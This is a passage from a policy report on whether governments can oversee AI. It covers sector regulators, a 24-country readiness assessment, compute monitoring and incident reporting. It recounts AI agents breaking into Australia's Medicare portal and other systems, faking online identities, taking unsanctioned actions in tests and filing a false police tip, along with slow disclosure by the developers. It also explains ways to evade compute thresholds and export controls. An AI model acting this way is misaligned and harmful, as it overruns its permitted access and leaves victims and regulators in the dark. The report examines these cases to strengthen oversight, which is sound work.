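The Emirati example supports the reply to Chowdhury and Das that a government need not wait for a new AI office, because its existing sector regulators can do much of what that office would do. A central bank already registers banks, inspects them regularly and can withdraw their licences, and it can add AI to its supervision without a new statute. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that sector authorities also keep pace with technology better than a legislature does, though with some loss of democratic control.

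The mapping gives this reply some support. Sector-specific documents contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Of the sample's 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers, 15 are in five documents from financial regulators or their advisers. Two incident-reporting rules in the sample specify a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence, and one of them comes from the council that administers Brazil's courts.

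But a sector regulator has authority only over the organisations it already supervises. A banking supervisor can ask a bank how it uses a chatbot, but it cannot order the chatbot's developer to disclose its test results. Of the 97 sector provisions, 25 apply to AI providers. Four of these call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Sector regulation is therefore much better suited to harm from a particular use, such as a faulty credit decision, than to a fault in a model that affects all its customers.

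There is also little evidence from the countries that need this approach most. All the sector-specific documents come from ten jurisdictions, and India is the only lower-middle-income country among them. India's document on finance is an advisory committee's report, which does not bind banks. The sample has no such documents from Kenya or Nigeria, although both have banks to supervise. Sector regulators in poor countries may be short of people who understand AI. Still, the approach fits Chowdhury and Das's advice to begin with two or three sectors.

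### The readiness assessment of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues cover the United States and China, which the mapping leaves out. They led the project for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, with contributions from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel on AI (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So several contributors have a stake in the systems being assessed.

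The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones, and only three from the lower income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the government has a register of its own AI applications. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and rated each indicator from S (highest) to D. The cutoff was 31 August 2026. The researchers treat S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements" and publish no overall ranking.

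On the indicator for government organisation and resources, for instance, a country reaches tier A if it has:

- a permanent body or post responsible for AI governance
- mandatory rules for the government's own use of AI
- at least one supporting measure, such as a public budget, a register, staff training or an audit report.

Tier S also requires evidence that the government acted on an auditor's recommendations. The assessment is stricter than the mapping in this respect, because a law alone is not enough for the highest marks on such indicators.

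Countries did best on institutions. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting AI standards, and more than half had them for coordinating between agencies. Fewer than 40 per cent had them for adversarial testing and about a quarter for reporting incidents. Only about a fifth, or roughly five of the 24 countries, had them for controlling how companies deploy AI. Even if all five were high-income, about eight of the 13 high-income countries would lack such arrangements.

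High-income countries did better overall, but the lowest-income group scored about the same as the upper-middle-income group. This is weak evidence about poor countries in general, because the lowest-income group contains only three countries, one of them India, and the researchers chose countries partly because public information about them was available. Countries with very weak administrations probably publish less, so they were less likely to be included.

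The scores rest on published documents. A "no" means the researchers found no evidence, so a government that keeps its work confidential can look as unprepared as one that does nothing. The scores also don't measure the size of an arrangement. None of the 130 questions asks how many people a regulator employs, and a US$1 million funding programme counts the same as a US$100 million one. France, Germany and Italy also get credit for EU regulations, whatever the state of their own authorities. Governments grade themselves under the health regulations but not here, though those that publish more have an advantage.

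### Shortages of people, power and information

Rich and poor countries both lack specialists, but the shortage is much worse in poor ones. The EU AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit and may need four times as many to supervise general-purpose models. It can also pay for outside help. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, has a contract to support the office's work on the risk of losing control of AI systems. Bangladesh's planned data authority will probably begin with about a dozen officials.

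Many rich states also lack legal power over developers, often by choice. Britain, Canada and Japan have funded bodies that test models but have not given them authority over the companies. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government preferred sector rules because its priority was commercialising AI. Only two of the 136 evaluation provisions in the mapping bind a model's developer, one in the EU's Act and one in South Korea's, though the paper's abstract counts only the EU's. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted much stricter duties, but none of their general AI bills had passed by July. Chile's government, in office since March 2026, has not backed its predecessor's bill, which suggests a lack of will as much as of capacity.

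Regulators almost everywhere have little of the information that companies hold. Fewer than a quarter of the mapped provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not. Ninety of the 136 evaluation provisions allow or require organisations to assess themselves. The UN's scientific panel on AI found in July 2026 that developers still ran many safety assessments themselves, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). The panel also warned that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

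Hiring staff does not solve this problem if the regulator lacks legal power, as the AI Office's experience before August suggests. Legal power may not be enough either, because a company can refuse to comply if it has little to lose in that country. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is a serious threat in a market the size of the EU. If Kenya passed the same rule, a developer in California might find it cheaper to withdraw its product than to open its records, even if the new commissioner had a full staff.

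## Monitoring computing power

The main attraction of monitoring compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is that a government with nobody able to examine a model may still be able to count chips. AI developers hold most of the information that regulators lack, but training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and other organisations keep records of those chips. The manufacturer knows how many it sold, a customs office logged their arrival, and an electricity company supplies the building where they run.

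Governments have made little use of these records so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring compute and enforcing limits on it. It finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures companies report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm them.

### From the factory to a checked report

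A complete regime would follow chips from the factory to a finished model in five steps, and each would demand something different of a national authority:

| Step | Who holds the data | What the authority must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sale and export | Chip designers, server makers, customs offices | Identify the real buyer, grant or refuse a licence, visit the buyer later |
| Chip registry | Manufacturers have serial numbers; owners know of resales | Oblige owners to report every resale, loss and scrapping |
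| Data centre declaration | Operators and electricity suppliers | Find sites that did not declare themselves |
| Report of a large training run | The developer, and its cloud provider if it rents chips | Fix a counting method and compel a report |
| Check | All of the above | Compare the records, enter the site, demand an explanation |

Tracking advanced chips starts at a small number of factories. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made the more advanced generations of logic chips, and that only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States made the most advanced ones. A country that imports chips needs a customs office that records them correctly. Researchers have already used ordinary customs data to identify countries through which buyers route chips to evade export controls.

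A chip registry would resemble nuclear accounting, with chips in place of plutonium. Chips are easier to count because they are separate items, so an honest operator's books should balance exactly. Suppose an operator declares 32,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who picks 95 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − (31/32)⁹⁵ ≈ 0.95). Two people could do this in a day or two. They would need a legal right to enter the building and a way to confirm that each chip is the one on the list. In most countries, the right of entry would be harder to obtain than the staff.

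The United States briefly tried the declaration step. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and cloud providers to report clusters linked by fast networks and capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 100,000 of them to meet that threshold. The next president revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is administratively possible, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company were determined to cheat.

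The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer counts the operations and can stay below the threshold, for example, by training a large "teacher" model, never releasing it, and using its output to train a smaller model. It can also buy a finished model and adapt it, which usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. An authority needs staff who know enough about training to ask which runs the developer left out.

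To check a developer's report, officials have to compare it with someone else's records. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold, but its cloud provider billed it for a million chip-days (one chip for one day). At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that is 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed, and still 1.7 × 10²⁵ if the chips were busy only a fifth of the time. An official with a spreadsheet can see that the report doesn't match the bill. The developer may answer that it spent most of the chip-days on abandoned experiments or on serving customers, and officials would need its internal logs to check this.

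### Where the largest computers are

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. This count excludes smaller clusters but covers the machines that could train the largest models. Two national authorities could therefore oversee about nine tenths of the computing power in these supercomputers. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands joined them, the five governments would also cover most of the supply of new advanced chips. The Netherlands is included because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

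None of these five governments is weak in the way Bangladesh's is. The United States had a reporting requirement for computing power and dropped it. So for the largest sites, whether two governments choose to monitor them matters far more than how well the other 190 or so are staffed.

### A training run in chips and megawatts

How many authorities a regime needs depends on how small a site can be and still matter. The number of chips, N, that a training run requires is

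N = C / (s × u × t)

where C is the number of operations in the run, s is the speed of one chip in operations per second, u is the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 40 per cent of capacity, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or some 32,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 37,000 American homes. Over 90 days it uses about 97 gigawatt-hours.

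An electricity company would know about a large new data centre because it would have had to plan the connection, probably years in advance. In many countries the state owns the grid, so even a weak government could get a list of such customers by writing to its own utility.

The number of chips a run needs depends on their speed and on how long the run lasts. The same run would need about 8,000 chips if they were four times as fast, or about 7,900 of the slower chips if it lasted a full year. A rule that counts chips has to account for their speed as well, and would still miss a developer who uses fewer chips for longer.

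### Ten times better training

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If training becomes ten times more efficient, a model that took 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵, which about 3,200 chips drawing 4.5 megawatts can do in 90 days. A factory or a large hospital can draw that much power, so the utility's list of customers who do will be far longer and less informative.

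No public register shows how many sites exist at each size, so the following count is based on assumptions. Suppose the largest site has the equivalent of a million of these chips, the second largest half as many, the third a third as many, and so on. Suppose also that a tenth of the sites at each size are outside the United States and China, in line with the UN panel's shares of computing power.

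| | Run of 10²⁶ operations | Same ability with ten times better training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Power | 45 MW | 4.5 MW |
| Sites large enough | 31 | 311 |
| Sites outside the US and China | 3 | 31 |
| National authorities needed, at most | 5 | 33 |

The last row assumes that every site outside the two big powers is in a different country, so the true number is lower. But those sites are probably smaller on average. If so, few of them appear in the middle column and more than a tenth appear in the right-hand one, which would make the rise steeper than the table shows. After a hundredfold gain, 320 chips would be enough, and the pattern gives about 300 sites outside the two powers, so almost any government might have one.

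Some of this gain has already happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations, and many took considerably less. Those models would have fallen below the revoked American order's reporting threshold for training runs. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same figure.

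backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post's example is a proposal known as Plan A, under which developers would publish improvements in training methods, because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publication helps developers whom nobody is watching. Another commenter adds that covert projects would then be easier, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

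Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the same forum about the cost of training, replies that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. The statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since would cut this about threefold. If so, matching it today would still take around 10²⁶ operations, or the 32,000 chips of the example. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov just lowered an earlier one because of Anthropic's disclosure. If they are right, the compute argument still works for now, but at a threefold improvement a year, a tenfold gain would take only about two years (ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1).

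Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, because it also reflects better methods. But Kaplan points out that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss is also harder for national authorities to check, because an outsider can count chips and read an electricity meter, but only someone with access to the model can measure its loss. A regime that used loss instead of compute would therefore depend even more on the developer's cooperation.

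### Chips that reach the wrong buyer

Governments enforce export controls more actively than any other part of compute monitoring, and the United States has been tightening them since 2022 to keep advanced chips from China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the American controls. Dennis (2026) reports in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that American prosecutors have brought four cases since 2025 over the same smuggling route. Shell companies used false paperwork to move Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars to China. Dennis describes the bureau as short of money by comparison.

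Court cases cannot show how much gets past the controls. Ansari cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who judges the controls "mostly successful" and says that most assessments find diversion is small, though these assessments cannot count undetected shipments.

A rough calculation suggests that extra enforcement staff would help more by tracing smuggling networks than by checking more consignments. If a smuggler splits 3,200 chips into 20 consignments, officials check one consignment in twenty, and a check exposes the fraud half the time, the chance of catching at least one consignment is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.975²⁰). Yet on average the smuggler loses only 2.5 per cent of the chips. Doubling the number of checks raises the loss to 5 per cent, which the smuggler can still tolerate. Losses could be much larger if investigators traced a caught consignment to the shell company and from there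 to the other nineteen. That requires staff who can read company registers and bank records in several countries, and cooperation from those countries' authorities.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries the bureau considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters report the transactions. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the rule for offering no country-by-country evidence.

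Chip smugglers, like smugglers of the goods that resolution 1540 covers, can choose the port with the laxest customs. Yet Singapore is on the list even though its civil service is among the most capable in the world. Diverted chips are easier to hide in a busy port. A thousand of them are hard to notice among 100,000 legitimate ones a month, but they would triple the trade of a country that normally imports 500. Capable authorities in trading hubs may therefore matter more for monitoring chips than better customs offices in the poorest countries.

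A shortage of inspectors does not explain every failure on the American side. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a gap of up to 18 months in which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have been able to buy advanced chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that such sales need one, and Trump administration officials dispute that the gap ever existed. If it did, extra inspectors would have found nothing illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over possible chip diversion. The outcome may show whether officials lacked the staff to handle the case properly or had little interest in it.

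The new rule places most of the work on companies. Exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Officials in Washington will have to judge whether a government tolerated the evasion or lacked the means to stop it, and a country with a weak customs service could lose access to chips whatever they conclude.

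### Rented chips

A developer can rent time on chips in another country over the internet, so the chips never cross the border where export controls apply. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives remote access through data centres in third countries as the reason for the rule. It also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the bureau, wrote and directed the rule.

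Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they use controlled chips to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the chips' speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers they work with. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is 750 such chips. At 40 per cent use, they would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations,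 and about 13 months for one of 10²⁵.

The limit is strict for a single site and counts linked data centres together, but a customer could still rent just under 750 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Five providers could supply the 3,200 chips for the more efficient run, and 43 could supply the 32,000 for the original. Ansari calls this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports, and cites a calculation that the training of the language model BLOOM could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations. To notice, providers would have to share customer information, and most compete with one another.

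Splitting the work between cities slows the exchange of data between chips. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case synchronising the sites only every 38 minutes. Ansari's sources doubt whether this method can keep up with frontier models, which are far larger.

The provider of rented compute holds the best evidence of its use, because it knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. To use this evidence, the authority where the provider is based needs the power to require customer checks and the staff to read the results, and it may be the only authority with either. If a Chinese company rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre, Malaysia can inspect the building and the United States can withhold the next shipment of chips, but neither can see the customer's code.

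### Chips that run models

Thresholds for training compute do not cover the compute a model uses after training. A developer can make a model more capable without further training by letting it work longer on each question, and no existing limit counts the extra operations. Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing this use of compute.

Models can also be run at a much smaller scale. If one copy of an open-weight model needs a single server with eight chips, the 32,000 chips of the worked example could run 4,000 copies at once. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one copy, and the server draws about 11 kilowatts, less than a restaurant kitchen. No plausible system for counting chips would detect that server. Compute monitoring can show who is able to train a new frontier model or run one on an enormous scale, but it cannot detect misuse of a model that people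 can already download.

AI developers know how they divide their chips between training, research and customers. Anthropic publishes such a breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also promises access for outside evaluators. No authority required the company to do this, and it can stop at any time.

### Which technical checks work today

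Ansari grades the 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use:

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; recognising training jobs with the provider's help; coarse monitoring of electricity; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; suspending cloud customers; export controls; reporting rules |
| Usable after engineering work | Customer identity checks; locating chips by software; a chip registry |
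| Needs research | Meters inside chips; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve with digital keys |

Most methods of monitoring computing power that work now rely on ordinary records and visits, and few depend on special hardware. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed.

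The usable checks also require staff, sometimes more than they appear to. Programs that recognise AI training from a job's electricity and network use have reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests with ten types of model. Suppose a provider handles 2,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which are training runs that the customer should have reported, and the program is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It flags 19 of the 20, along with 99 other jobs, so analysts have to review 118 jobs to find the 19. A team of four could manage that, but an office with one part-time official could not. The 95 per cent figure also comes from tests with cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested what happens when a customer disguises the job.

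Electricity monitoring is cruder. It can reveal a large site, and infrared satellite images can show the heat from an undeclared one, but a supercomputer used for climate modeling looks much the same as one used for AI training. Ansari found no published estimate of how often other computing is mistaken for AI training in such monitoring.

Locating chips by software looks like the most useful of the checks that are nearly ready, because it requires so little from the importing country. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most 750 km away (300,000 km/s × 0.005 s / 2), and China is more than 1,800 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several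 years. An exporting state or an international body could operate it without local officials. The check would show that the chip was outside China, but not who was renting it.

Off-switches and remote disabling would go further, but importing countries have reason to object because the governments that control chip production, above all the American government, could shut down the importers' computers. International inspectors have no such power over nuclear plants. Some proposals would share control among several governments, but none has a detailed design.

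Meters inside chips would count operations directly, removing much of the reliance on developers' own figures. Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips carried them, or at least five and a half years in total. If training efficiency kept tripling every year for that long, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need about 400 times fewer operations and would fit on fewer than 80 of the chips in the worked example.

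## Reporting AI incidents

Counting chips can show which companies are able to train a powerful model, but governments need incident reports to learn what the model does once it is running. Several serious AI incidents came to light in 2026, and the public record includes enough dates to show where the delays occurred.

### From the event to a warning abroad

For an AI incident to be reported, someone has to notice it, work out that an AI system caused it, and know whom to tell. The authority that receives the report then has to triage and investigate it, and warn other states if the same fault could affect them.

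| Step | What it takes | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | Logs, and people or programs that search them | The developer, sometimes the victim |
| Recognise an AI incident | Enough of the record to link the event to a model | The developer |
| Tell the right body | A known address, and a duty or a wish to report | The developer, or an organisation using the system |
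| Sort and investigate | Rules for setting priorities, analysts, the power to demand records | The developer, plus the victim's own server logs |
| Warn other states | A common format and a channel that protects secrets | The authority |

Searching the logs is hard even for the company that owns them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the model did, and on 30 July reported three break-ins at outside organisations. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth break-in there, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.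 A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious.

No regulator could repeat this by hand, since reading 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 900 people a full year. A regulator could have a model read the transcripts, as Anthropic did, but would first have to obtain them.

When a government runs the model, it holds the evidence itself. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the tests it reported on in the summer, so it did not have to ask anyone for the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, reports that one agent in the institute's tests created fake online identities to get into secure systems.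 The institute was partly responsible for the incidents it disclosed, because it had chosen to leave internet access on, as was then its standard practice.

Even a developer that has noticed an incident may keep quiet about it. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

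### Duties and deadlines

By December 2026 the EU and two American states had passed laws that oblige AI companies to report incidents. They differ in whom they cover and how long they allow:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed |
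| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatory to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
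| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The first row covers AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the EU has deferred the main date for the duties on such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, the hospital with the faulty triage software has no firm European deadline. Once the duty applies, the hospital must tell the software's provider first, then the distributor and the national authority.

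The code of practice defines "without undue delay". Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then update an open case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

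California's law covers only four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into a government server and hurt nobody, the incident would normally fall outside all four. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the company's 2026 models did not reach that threshold. Even a fully staffed state office could therefore receive no reports.

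Each of these deadlines runs from when the company learns of the incident, not from when it happens. Similarly, the 48 hours allowed under the health regulations begin only when a report reaches national officials. A company that rarely searches its logs can therefore go months without noticing an incident and still meet every deadline.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never meant to release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model could not find the figure, so it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI also described activity on three other Australian government sites and reported no access to individual medical records, in a statement that *OpenAI promises to do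 better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes at length.

The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembled a timeline. In Australian time it runs as follows:

| Dates | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Nobody notices until OpenAI reviews its past runs | 54 |
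| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI has documented the breach but has not told Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 11 September | OpenAI's email waits in a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 1 |
| 11 to 15 September | Agency staff confirm the weakness | 4 |
| 15 to 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 4 |

No Australian official was in a position to act on a report until 83 of the 92 days had passed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

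OpenAI chose to wait 29 days before reporting the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) includes an apology. A legal deadline would have helped. Under the code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it came. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due by 15 August.

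Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, the largest part of the delay. Better security staff at Services Australia might have, because the agent ran commands and wrote files on the agency's own server. Something similar happened at Hugging Face in July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice its agent's intrusion until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it. So a capable victim can detect an attack before the developer does. But Hugging Face is a technology company, and few ministries in rich or poor countries watch their statistics pages as closely.

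The agency's cybersecurity team checked its public inbox once a day and found the email after almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. More staff could have saved perhaps three or four of the nine days inside government, but officials spent the rest passing the news upwards, which requires an instruction about whom to call. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI had offered a briefing, though one official could have replied to the offer in a few minutes.

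Analysts do matter once a report arrives. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open other systems. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An authority that filed away the first report without analyzing it would have been wrong about the most urgent point, since stolen credentials need replacing at once.

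On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not publish the review's findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that the country will set up a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislation is not due before 2027.

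### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable, though the tip had gone no further than the spam folder (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

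The delay arose because the police, who had the false tip from the first day, could not tell that a machine had written it. More detectives would have read it sooner and perhaps wasted a morning on it. Only Anthropic's transcripts connected the tip to a model, and only Anthropic could read them.

An authority could still have helped by comparing cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the Philadelphia case with others, including a second in which Claude submitted forms on a government website. A single police department sees only one odd tip, but an office that receives reports from every affected agency and from several developers can see whether the same behaviour is appearing in different places. Two or three analysts could do that work. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal. On its own initiative, it briefed the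 White House and notified each agency separately, but no law in the table above clearly required it to tell anyone.

### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission's inquiries concern the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's break-ins, and in these cases too, the developers caused the first delay. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Another, from April, went unnoticed for about three, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and colleagues. The letter also says Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

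Casar and colleagues also complain that Anthropic would not give them the information they requested. Companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress, but the AI Office can demand documents if the AI Act covers these incidents. That depends on the scope of the Act's research exemption.

The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The argument for the companies is that the agents were in training or under test, so the exclusion covers whatever they did. The main objection is that the next sentence of the Act removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exclusion. The agents did act on real organisations' systems, but the Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to operate outside one.

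A second objection is that the Act seems to cover unreleased models to some extent. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen well before release. Signatories to the code of practice are also meant to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development, though a voluntary code cannot widen the law.

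The exemption looks stronger for some incidents than for others. OpenAI never meant to sell its Medicare agent, so a similar breach in Lisbon might well escape the Act. The case for applying the Act is better for Anthropic's January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company later released.

If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Office will have no right to be told about incidents like the Medicare, Hugging Face, Philadelphia and Anthropic cases, which all happened during training, testing or other internal work. Doubling the size of its safety unit would not change that. Computer crime and data protection law would still apply, but the incidents would then go to the police or a privacy regulator, who would be looking for an offender or leaked personal data and would have little reason to ask why the model behaved as it did.

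### When reports arrive by the hundred

Laws that do produce reports can instead overload the office that receives them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is a rise from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of these breaches probably involve attackers using AI rather than failures of an AI developer's own model, but they show how many reports a regulator can receive when hacked organisations know they have been hacked and the law tells them where to report it.

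A short surge in reports can overwhelm an office that normally keeps up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator can handle ten reports a day, 1.5 times the spring rate. After 16 days at 52 a day, it has handled 160 and has about 670 waiting. If reports then fall back to the spring rate, it reduces the backlog by only about three a day and needs some 200 days to clear it. With twice the staff, it would have about 510 waiting after the surge and would clear them in under 40 days.

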